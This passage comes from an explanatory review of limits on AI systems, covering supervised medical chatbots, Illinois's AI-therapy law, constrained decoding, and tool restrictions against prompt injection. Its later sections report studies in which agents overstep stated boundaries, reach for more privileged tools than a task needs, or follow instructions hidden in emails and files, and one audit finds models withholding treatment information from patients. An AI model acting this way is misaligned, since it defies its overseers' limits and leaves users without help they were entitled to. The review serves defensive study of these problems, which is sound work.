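The design saves time because the physician does not have to be available during the interview, but the patient has to wait for an answer. For a rash that has lasted a month, a few hours hardly matter, and the patient may still get an answer sooner than through an ordinary appointment. Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, shortens the wait by having a physician rate every reply within 15 minutes, according to Vedadi and colleagues. That requires a physician to be available whenever patients are chatting.

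A few hours can matter a great deal if the patient is bleeding. One simulated patient, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain, had vomited twice in the past week. Guardrailed AMIE asked about her meals, medicines and family, but not about what the vomit looked like. She mentioned that it seemed to contain coffee grounds, a strong sign of bleeding in the stomach or nearby, only after AMIE read back its summary and asked whether it had missed anything. A clinician interviewing the same character asked directly about blood and learned that she had also passed black, tarry stools.

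The system told her that this could be "a sign of something significant" and added it to her record. When she asked whether it might be cancer, the system said it could not discuss specific possibilities and that instructions would come by email. Its draft message recommended an urgent camera examination of her stomach. The reviewing physician added that if the vomiting returned, she should go to hospital without waiting for the appointment. A real patient would not have received that warning until the physician had read the note.

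The ban as written covers "go to hospital now", since that is a recommendation based on the patient's own symptoms. None of the three phases includes a step for stopping the interview and sending the patient to an emergency department. This makes the limit unsound for the patients who need care most urgently. The operator could easily improve it by exempting emergency instructions from the ban and having the checker look for missing warnings as well as forbidden advice. It could also show every patient a fixed list of symptoms that call for an ambulance, which the ban would allow because the list is not tailored to anyone. In interviews after the study, some of the reviewing physicians asked for a direct way to send patients to emergency care, including by calling an ambulance.

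### A hundred real patients

The next study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), loosened the limit. AMIE interviewed 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice who had booked urgent appointments for new problems. At the end of the chat, it tentatively told patients which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, what next steps their clinician might want to discuss. It also wrote a full management plan, but the researchers kept this from both patients and clinicians.

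In exchange, the patients had much closer supervision. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to end it. The physician then talked to the patient and corrected any errors. Within five days, the patient saw a different clinician, who had received the transcript and a summary. Each patient therefore took more clinician time than an ordinary visit would have, which is reasonable for a first trial but would defeat the purpose in routine use.

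The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats. By the same calculation as for the Woebot trial, this cannot rule out that about 3% of chats would need stopping. The supervisors did step in with comments three times. One comment asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency and another explained when to seek emergency care, even though clinic staff had already screened out anyone who seemed to need it. The third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. The study also excluded pregnant patients and those whose main complaint was about mental health. AMIE is meant to tell patients to go to an emergency department when necessary, but Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study whether it does so with real patients, because nobody in the trial needed to go.

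Eight weeks after the appointments, physicians used the patients' records to work out the final diagnoses for the 98 who had attended. AMIE's list included the correct diagnosis in 90% of cases, ranked it in the top three in 75%, and ranked it first in 56%. A patient who remembers only the first item will therefore often remember a wrong diagnosis, and the supervisors worried that AMIE could feed health anxiety. The clinicians, however, said patients arrived better prepared and less anxious than those who had searched online.

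This was a *single-arm* study, meaning every patient used AMIE and there was no comparison group. Such a study can show that a busy clinic can run the system, that patients will finish the chat, and that obvious disasters are not common, but not whether patients did better or worse than they would have without AMIE, or whether telling them possible diagnoses was better than withholding them. Independent physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', but the clinicians had already been sent AMIE's list and could also examine the patient and read the medical records. Patients also knew that someone was watching, which may have kept them from arguing with the chatbot or testing it. To learn whether the looser limit helps, researchers could randomly assign patients to see the list or not, and compare what the two groups do before and after the appointment.

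### How much does unsupervised advice help?

These patients could take their lists to a clinician within days, but many people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have to decide alone what to do next. Bean and colleagues studied such decisions in a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, which the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls the largest user study of its kind. About 1,300 people in the UK read medical scenarios, tried to name the condition and chose what to do, such as calling their doctor or going to urgent care. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* reports that the ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Some people used one of three language models, and a control group used any other method they chose, such as an internet search.

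On their own, the models identified the conditions in about 95% of cases. People who used the models identified the conditions in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, no better than the control group, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, concluded that people "struggle to get useful advice" from models that have the medical knowledge (Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

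That explains the result for conditions better than the result for actions. On their own, the models recommended the right action only a little more than 56% of the time. When people used them, accuracy fell by only about 12 percentage points on actions, compared with about 60 on conditions, so much of the trouble with actions came from the models themselves. The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are far behind current models, and a new trial might find a larger benefit.

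The Oxford trial suggests that people would have lost little on average from a ban on advice, provided they could still use the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice also found little average benefit. Neither trial supports leaving people with no information at all, since the control group in the Oxford trial could look things up. The Oxford trial also suggests that a structured interview could help whether or not advice is banned, because laypeople may not know which details matter, and an assistant that asks for them can save users from having to guess. Users would still have to understand the answer and act on it, and a message from a physician might help with that.

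### Advice withheld without a physician

Many models already hold back from laypeople even when no operator tells them to. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 audit of 41 models. The researchers described 19 mental-health cases from three points of view: a clinician's, a relative's and the patient's. They asked for recommendations each time and collected 35,055 replies. The models advised seeing a professional in 95% of replies to patients and relatives, compared with 66% of replies to clinicians. Many answered clinicians as a colleague would, but gave everyone else simpler and more hedged advice.

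Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what they would recommend, models suggested it in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% of replies to relatives and 18% of replies to patients. Models that never volunteered it to patients still rated it a good choice for them when scoring a list of drugs. When patients asked specifically about medication, models suggested it in 79% of replies, so patients could usually get the information, but only if they knew to ask about drugs.

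Gringras found a similar pattern in the alprazolam case, where a model gave a tapering schedule to a psychiatrist but not to a patient. The new audit is much broader, but it has a serious confounder. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, while the patient's version named it in only seven. Some of the caution may therefore be good judgment about an uncertain diagnosis. Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, carries significant risks for someone with anorexia or bulimia, whose own description might sound much like binge eating. Flathers and colleagues also did not score the replies as right or wrong, so the audit cannot show how many patients the fuller answer would have helped.

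Guardrailed AMIE withholds more than these models do, but a physician receives what it withholds and can pass it on. When a general chatbot leaves out a treatment and tells the user to see a professional, it doesn't send that information to anyone. The user has to find an appointment, pay for it in many countries, and explain everything again. An operator that cannot provide a physician could at least have the assistant write a summary for the user to take to the appointment, including questions and treatments worth raising. AMIE did something similar in the Boston clinic.

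### Illinois's law on AI in therapy

Illinois requires a similar division of labour in therapy. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB1806), which became law on August 1, 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy or offer it to the public, including through AI on the internet. These professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, produce treatment plans without their review and approval, or detect emotions or mental states. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

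Professionals may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills, keep records, write up therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data and find referrals. They remain fully responsible for the results. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first agree in writing.

The Illinois Act and Google's guardrailed AMIE both require a professional to approve a plan, but AMIE conducts the whole patient interview itself, while Illinois requires a person to do that too. Under the Act, even "understanding or reflecting" a client's thoughts and emotions is therapeutic communication, so a therapist could not have an AI take a new client's history by asking about their distress. An assistant limited to reflection would also break the rule if it worked in a clinical or professional setting.

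This prevents a chatbot from mishandling a vulnerable client in a therapist's name, but it also rules out some uses that could protect clients. Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states might stop a therapist from using software that flags suicidal messages between sessions. The Act exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, but does not specify whether a general chatbot can qualify. If it can, the strictest limits apply where a licensed professional is already involved, while someone who cannot get an appointment may turn to an unsupervised chatbot.

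The law also makes it harder to test whether its limits are in the right place. A closely supervised trial of a chatbot that conducts therapy, like the one of Therabot, would probably be illegal in Illinois. A later bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026), would exempt AI-assisted therapy within approved research programmes. It went to a House subcommittee on AI in healthcare in March 2026.

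## What does forcing the form of an output guarantee, and what does it cost?

Guardrailed AMIE used constrained decoding to keep most of each note in the format its physicians expected. The same technique can make an assistant choose from a fixed list, such as four levels of urgency or twenty approved replies. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether forcing the form of an output makes its content worse. The best evidence now suggests that most of the decline comes from making a model reason and fill in a form at the same time, and that the effect is much smaller in newer models.

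### How a mask works

The operator first defines which outputs are valid. The definition could be a list of options, a *grammar* (a set of rules for building valid text) or a *schema* (a list of fields and the kind of value each may hold). Many schemas describe JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. For example, a health assistant might output `{"urgency": "today"}`.

At each step, the decoder blocks invalid tokens by setting their probability to zero, then rescales the others so that they add up to 1. This is called *masking*. If $h$ is the text so far, $p(v \mid h)$ is the model's probability for the token $v$, and $A(h)$ is the set of tokens the rules permit next, the new probability is

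$$q(v \mid h) = \begin{cases} p(v \mid h)/Z(h) & \text{if } v \in A(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad Z(h) = \sum_{u \in A(h)} p(u \mid h).$$

$Z(h)$ is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. Suppose a model is about to label the urgency of the message about a tight chest and new pills. It gives "today" a probability of 0.5, "possibly" 0.3 and "emergency" 0.2, but "possibly" is not on the operator's list. Masking "possibly" leaves $Z(h) = 0.7$. Dividing by that total raises "today" to about 0.71 and "emergency" to about 0.29, which leaves "today" two and a half times as likely as "emergency", as before.

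Masking takes little computing time. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured two popular decoders on five small models. One slowed generation by less than 4%, and the other by 9% to 13% on four of the five.

The guarantee applies only to outputs that finish. Even if a mask blocks every invalid token, the output can be left incomplete when the model reaches the software's length limit. This is probably why Nguyen and colleagues found that only 88% of one small model's masked JSON answers to school mathematics problems could be parsed as JSON.

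### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

The proof that a sound mask cannot hurt, which Nguyen and colleagues published in October 2026, is short. It holds the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed. Let the right answer $Y^*$ consist of the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$. The probability that the model writes it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The mask divides each of them by the total for its step, $Z_t$:

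$$P_C(Y^*) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(s_t \mid h_t)}{Z_t} = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*).$$

A mask divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens at that step. This total cannot exceed 1, so masking cannot make an answer less likely if all its tokens are allowed. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the model writes it 40% of the time. If the allowed tokens total 0.7 at the first step and 1 at the second, masking raises this to 57%. If the rules forbid any token of the right answer, the mask is unsound and that answer's probability falls to zero.

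The same holds if the software always takes the most likely token instead of choosing at random, because a permitted token that ranked first before the mask still ranks first after it.

A mask that reflects knowledge about the answer can help a lot. In one of the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, models had to join the last letters of four names. A mask that enforced only the JSON format left Llama 3 8B's accuracy at 54%. Also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", which the mask corrected to "oyaa".

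The proof depends on counting an answer as right only if it has both the required form and the right content. Some models put correct JSON inside the marks that set off a block of code. Many programs would accept this, but the researchers' schema did not, so they counted these answers as failures. Partly for such reasons, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school mathematics when they asked for JSON without a mask, and 87% with one. Almost none of the unmasked answers were readable under the strict rules, so the mask raised the score by correcting the form of the answers, not by teaching the model mathematics.

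### Why masking one token at a time distorts choices

A mask checks whether a token could begin a valid output, but not how likely the model is to finish that output validly. Suppose an operator permits only two replies to a user with chest pain: "You can wait and see" and "Call an ambulance now". Without the mask, the model starts with "You" with probability 0.9 and "Call" with probability 0.1 (these numbers are invented). After "You", it continues with "can wait and see" a tenth of the time and otherwise writes something that isn't on the list, such as "You need an ambulance". After "Call", it always completes the approved sentence.

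| Reply | No mask | Mask | Retry until the reply is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can wait and see" | 9% | 90% | 47% |
| "Call an ambulance now" | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| Other sentences recommending an ambulance | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Without a mask, the model recommends an ambulance 91% of the time. With one, the decoder accepts "You" as the first word 90% of the time, because an approved reply begins with it. The only approved way to finish that sentence is "You can wait and see", so nine in ten users get that reply. Before masking, it had a probability of 0.09 and the other approved reply had 0.10, so it should be chosen only 47% of the time when the output is limited to those two.

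This is consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, since "Call an ambulance now" is exactly as likely with the mask as without it. They compare masking with doing nothing. Under their definition, "You need an ambulance" would count as wrong because it is not on the list. That answer would serve the user well, but the mask has removed it.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that masking can distort a model's choices in this way. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from that paper. A grammar permits 17 strings of five digits: 00000 and the 16 strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. A model that assigns all strings equal probability should produce 00000 one time in 17. With a mask, it produces 00000 half the time, because it starts with 0 half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

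The ideal correction multiplies each token's masked probability by the chance that the model would finish with a valid output if left unconstrained after that token. In the ambulance example, this gives 0.9 × 0.1 for "You" and 0.1 × 1 for "Call", which scale to the 47% and 53% in the table. Computing this chance exactly is impractical for real grammars because it requires adding up every possible continuation. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model to estimate it from the decoder's record of its position in the grammar. The resulting output distribution was, on average, four to five times closer to the ideal than with plain masking, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and the method took at most 25% longer.

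Even with the ideal correction, the model would tell 47% of these users to wait, because the correction cannot restore the sentences missing from the list. A simpler remedy is to show the model the approved replies in its prompt, give each a one-token code, and mask all other tokens. No two replies then share a first token, and a model that favours an ambulance can output the matching code. The operator would still have to test whether it does.

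### Does asking for a form make models less accurate?

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models of that time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. On classification tasks, a JSON mode often did as well as free text or better. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was markedly better in JSON mode at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases. The researchers suggested that limiting the possible answers reduced mistakes in selecting one.

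Some of the losses came from the order of the output. On the task of joining last letters, every one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning, so the model had to answer before it had worked anything out. On school mathematics, the model's accuracy fell from 76% to 49% when the prompt asked for JSON with particular fields. Masking could not have caused that drop, because the test imposed the format only through instructions.

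Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They gave ten models problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic, and asked for answers in free text or in one of four formats. They then repeated the formatted tests with the same prompts and a mask. Across the six models with downloadable weights, average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so the request caused most of the loss. The mask raised the share of validly formatted answers from 56% to 92% but did not raise accuracy.

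The next table shows the change in accuracy compared with each model's free-text answers, in percentage points. The averages cover all three subjects and the available formats.

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
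| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did no worse on average when the prompt asked for a format, and some of them did better on logic puzzles. Their developers do not publish enough about training to show why. All ten models tested were fairly small or cheap and dated from 2024 and 2025, so these results do not show how the largest current models behave, though the trend is encouraging.

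A mask can harm a model's performance. GPT-5.4 nano did well with masked JSON, but masking its output in XML, another data format, lowered its mathematics score by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problems. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI had trained the newer model to handle masked JSON and that the training did not carry over to other formats. An operator therefore needs to test the exact combination of model and format it will use.

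Requiring a format seems to reduce accuracy mainly by cutting the model's reasoning short. In 71% of the answer pairs that Lee and colleagues compared, the formatted answer was shorter than the free-text one. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format made the answer much shorter or much longer. The loss mostly disappeared when a model answered in free text and then reformatted its answer. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model reason privately before it gave a formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11.

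Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, place more of the blame on the decoder. They measure the distortion at each step as $\log(1/Z)$, where $Z$ is the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens, and add it up over the whole output. A step adds about 0.1 when $Z$ is 0.9 and 4.6 when $Z$ is 0.01. A model about to write "The answer is" may give an opening JSON bracket almost no probability. If the decoder forces the bracket, the model has to continue from a beginning it would rarely have written, and its next choices may be worse.

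In their example, a model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and put the answer straight into a JSON field. It wrote 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. When it wrote a free draft first and then filled in the form with the draft in view, it gave the correct answer, 14. The same method raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 15% to 39%. But the draft both let the model work out the answer and made the form less surprising, so the improvement does not show how much harm the mask did on its own. The matched prompts in Lee and colleagues' experiment are better evidence on that question.

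The proof does not settle the question either, because it assumes the reasoning stays the same. A mask applied from the first token can change the reasoning or leave no room for it. The rules may allow the right answer but exclude the steps the model needs to find it.

### Reasoning first and constraining later

An operator can avoid most of this problem by applying the mask only to the final answer. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let a model reason in ordinary text until it produces the token that ends its reply. The decoder intercepts that token and makes the model write a short JSON answer before it stops. This adds only 5 to 20 tokens. The table shows accuracy for two older models on three of Tam and colleagues' tasks, including one that requires tracking objects as people swap them.

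| Task and model | Free text | Whole reply in JSON | Free reasoning, then masked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 66% | 49% | 78% |
| School mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| Last letters, Llama 3 8B | 42% | 28% | 70% |
| Last letters, Gemma 2 9B | 9% | 39% | 58% |
| Swapped objects, Llama 3 8B | 1% | 16% | 39% |
| Swapped objects, Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 51% | 51% |

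The free-text column and the last column use the same reasoning, so the very low free-text scores do not mean that the models reasoned badly. The scoring software looked for a phrase such as "answer is:" in the free text and counted the reply as wrong if it could not find a usable answer there. The masked answer was much easier to find. Some of the comparison figures also come from the 2024 study, whose prompts contained mistakes. Two versions of the object task, for instance, had instructions to choose one of "four" options but listed seven.

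Accuracy also depends on when the mask starts. When the researchers also let an opening curly bracket start the mask, models sometimes triggered it while still working through a problem, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by more than 30%.

### Small models and hidden errors

Models small enough to run on a phone have the most trouble with forced formats. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. In one condition, the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it. In another, a mask enforced a format that had room only for the answer.

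| | JSON requested | Answer-only form enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid form | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid form, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Software that can use only valid outputs got almost the same number of right answers from both methods. The mask mainly replaced broken outputs with well-formed wrong ones. A program can detect a broken output and try again or pass the case to a person, but it cannot detect a wrong answer from its form. About 20% of valid outputs were right without the mask and only 11% with it, so a valid form became weaker evidence that the model had understood the task.

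Ray also asked one of these models to fill in a calendar entry. Both methods produced a valid entry every time, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48% with it. All 104 incorrect entries with the mask had the wrong duration. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the entry was for 180 minutes.

This result is hard to reconcile with the proof. If the model was already writing valid entries and the mask permitted all of them, the mask should have changed nothing. The decoder may have enforced rules that the final check did not, such as a particular order of fields or pattern of spaces. Ray identified the field that went wrong but not the cause. The test used 200 examples and one small model, so it is weak evidence about larger models. But it shows that an operator can't judge a mask by counting valid outputs.

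The effect also varied among small models. One of the three, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the mask because it was so bad at producing JSON without one.

### Choosing from safe options

For safety, the most useful masks limit the model to a few short options whose consequences the operator has checked. A health assistant could reason about a message, then choose "emergency", "today", "this week" or "self-care". Ordinary software would then show the user a page clinicians had written for that level, so the model could not invent a dose or a diagnosis on it. Experts would write every word the user sees, as in a scripted chatbot, but a language model would sort the messages. Generative systems have understood users much better than older classifiers did.

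Limiting a model to suitable labels does little harm to its performance. In a small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, four models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and their accuracy barely changed when a mask permitted only those two words.

The list also needs an option for cases that do not fit. If a user writes only "I feel strange", a model limited to four levels of urgency has to pick one, and the label will look as certain as any other. An option such as "not enough information" could send the user to a follow-up question or a nurse. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's guide to its schema-enforcement feature, says the model will not omit a required field or choose an option that is not on the list. The feature also lets software detect when the model has refused a request for safety reasons, so a refusal does not have to be treated as an answer.

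A mask does not check whether "self-care" was the right choice for a user with a heart attack. In Chavan's tests, masks brought all five small models to 100% valid output, and on one task they fixed every error by making models write prices as numbers instead of text. But they could not make a model do its task correctly. One prompt required a web search and then an email. The smallest model requested only the search, which the schema allowed. A slightly larger one requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It filled in every required field, and the scoring software gave it full marks.

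Masks are also a poor way to ban an idea, because a model can express a forbidden judgment in permitted words. Nguyen and colleagues forbade the words "positive" and "negative" and permitted ten alternatives, such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing". The models still judged between 76% and 86% of the reviews correctly, a loss of 6 to 9 percentage points. The researchers consider this promising for filtering prohibited words, since the models could still give a useful answer.

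An operator that enforces a format therefore still needs separate safeguards for content, especially in free-text fields. It also needs to check a sample of correctly formatted outputs against the right answers. For a tool that sorts patients by urgency, that means counting the emergencies it labelled "self-care", since those labels would all pass a format check.

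## Do tool restrictions prevent more harm than a careful agent would?

A decoding mask can ensure that an agent's tool calls are well formed, but it can't stop the agent from making bad ones. An operator can rule out an action altogether by withholding the tool that performs it. In experiments so far, software-enforced restrictions have blocked hidden instructions far more reliably than most agents have resisted them. However, agents usually complete fewer tasks under these restrictions, and they can still do harm with their remaining tools.

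### An email assistant that can read but not send

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a builder. The assistant has to read the message, but it doesn't have to send, forward or delete anything. Under the principle of *least privilege*, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, a program should have only the access its task requires. An operator following this principle would give the assistant only a reading tool.

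The builder's message might contain a *prompt injection*, which is a set of instructions hidden in material an agent reads and meant to redirect it. These might tell the assistant to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The model reads the user's request and the builder's message as one long text, so it can mistake an instruction in the message for one from the user. If it has a forwarding tool, only its judgment protects the statements. Without the tool, it can't forward them even if it is fooled. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that operators should treat the list of visible tools as a safety control.

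A read-only assistant can still do harm. The hidden text might lead it to put a false account number in the summary, and the user might send money to that account. The restriction also blocks some legitimate requests, such as "Tell the builder Thursday is fine." An operator could add a tool that saves drafts, so that the user checks each reply before sending it. This takes a few seconds per message and protects the user only if they read the drafts.

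### How much restraint do agents show?

Restrictions would matter less if agents chose the weakest tool that could do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Any of the six tools could complete the task alone, but three had more power than the task needed. In one task, the agent has to enrol a student in a biology course. It can submit the request through the advising system or use an administrator's tool that ignores the enrolment rules. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

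Six of the 11 models used a stronger tool in more than 30% of tasks before they had tried all the ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so in 65%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made this much more common. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but in 13 tasks it switched to one after a single ordinary tool failed, and in 35 it switched after two failed.

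These rates leave out many cases because Yang and colleagues did not count agents that switched to a stronger tool after each ordinary one had failed once, even though a retry would have worked. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the same tasks and counted these cases too. Kimi K2.5 used a stronger tool too early in 18% of tasks, but used one at some point in 87%.

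General safety training did not reliably reduce early use of stronger tools. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with AgentAlign, an existing method for teaching agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67% to 11%, but its early use of stronger tools fell only from 69% to 63%. The other's harm score fell from 42% to 7%, but its early use of stronger tools rose from 50% to 61%. This makes sense because a request to enrol a student is harmless, and learning to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily teach a model to carry out harmless ones cautiously.

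Agents do worse when someone is trying to misdirect them. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to 122 working tools for cloud servers, databases, email and files, then placed malicious instructions in material the agents encountered during harmless tasks. The attacks succeeded 91% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went and 79% against agents that wrote a plan first.

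Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to misdirect because they follow complex instructions better. Their evidence is thin, because they tested four models and the pattern appeared only when agents worked step by step. In that setting, attacks succeeded 90% of the time against GPT-5 and 86% of the time against DeepSeek-v3. When agents planned first, attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5, at 71%.

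An agent can also overstep with no attacker involved. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models on 30 security-testing jobs, each designed so that an agent could reach the goal only by crossing a stated boundary. In one job, the agent had to find out whether an ordinary helpdesk user could read a restricted ticket, without changing any ticket's owner. The user could read it only by becoming its owner, so a careful agent would try the permitted route, fail and stop.

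The agents crossed a boundary in an estimated 558 of 1,440 runs. Software confirmed 227 of these crossings, and an AI judge identified the rest. The judge was too strict, since an expert who checked 50 of the crossings it flagged agreed with only 36. The share of runs within bounds ranged from 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 87% for Trinity Large Thinking, which could complete only 12% of the jobs even with no boundary. More capable agents can also stay within bounds more often. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81% of the unrestricted jobs, against 71% for Sonnet 4.6, and stayed within bounds in 70% of runs, about twice Sonnet 4.6's rate.

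Caldwell and colleagues also wrote each boundary both as a casual remark and as formal rules of engagement. The formal version made no clear difference overall. A model might not follow a boundary stated in its prompt. The violation rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where an agent can usually reach its goal without breaking a rule.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of needlessly strong tool use in ToolPrivBench but the worst record in ScopeBench. Among other differences between the tests, ToolPrivBench's tool descriptions often make the tools' power obvious and an agent can finish without the strong ones, while in ScopeBench an agent that respects the boundary has to give up. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that is cautious in one setting will be cautious in another.

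### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

A model may not recognise a prompt injection, so some researchers try to make recognition unnecessary. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (June 2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues proposed that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should have no way to trigger a consequential action, and they described six designs that work toward this.

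The strictest design only lets the model translate a customer's request into one of a few fixed actions, such as showing a link to the latest order, and the model never sees the results. A looser design has the agent commit to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry could change the text of the email, but it could not add a third step or another recipient.

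Other designs split the work between models. To collect this month's invoices, for example, a model with no tools reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A bad file might then be wrongly included, but it cannot affect anything else. Alternatively, a model with tools can make plans while another without tools reads untrusted text. The planner can pass on the second model's results but cannot read them. The planner can also write its plan as a computer program. The sixth design protects against users who try to manipulate a chatbot. After the model turns a customer's request into a database search, the software deletes the request, so a demand for a huge discount cannot influence the reply.

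Developers who use any of the six design patterns knowingly accept a somewhat less useful agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the planner, the sealed packages and the program. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a short program that ordinary software runs. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the program passes the text to a second model that cannot call tools. The text can affect which of the program's branches the software follows, but it cannot add a branch.

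Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on teams in which one agent gives jobs to others. They found that one agent might treat a web page as untrusted but quote it in its instructions to a second agent, which then trusts it. They closed this gap by making agents send each other instructions and data separately. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, with 949 attempts per model in each column.

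| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

To measure how much the defenses reduce task success, Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran the five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models. Separate channels lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

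Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before it saw any data. If a search reveals that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can only follow its program. This limit also caused some errors. When a helper agent could not find data for the right dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued with the wrong figures.

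GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test a careful agent was as secure as a restricted one and completed more tasks. However, the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every leading model in the contest. An attacker who finds wording that fools GPT-5.5 still cannot add a step to a CaMeL program.

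In Zhang and colleagues' study, attacks on planning agents still succeeded 79% of the time, even though the agents had plans to guide them. A plan apparently gives much stronger protection when software forces the agent to follow it.

### Hiding dangerous tools until a task needs them

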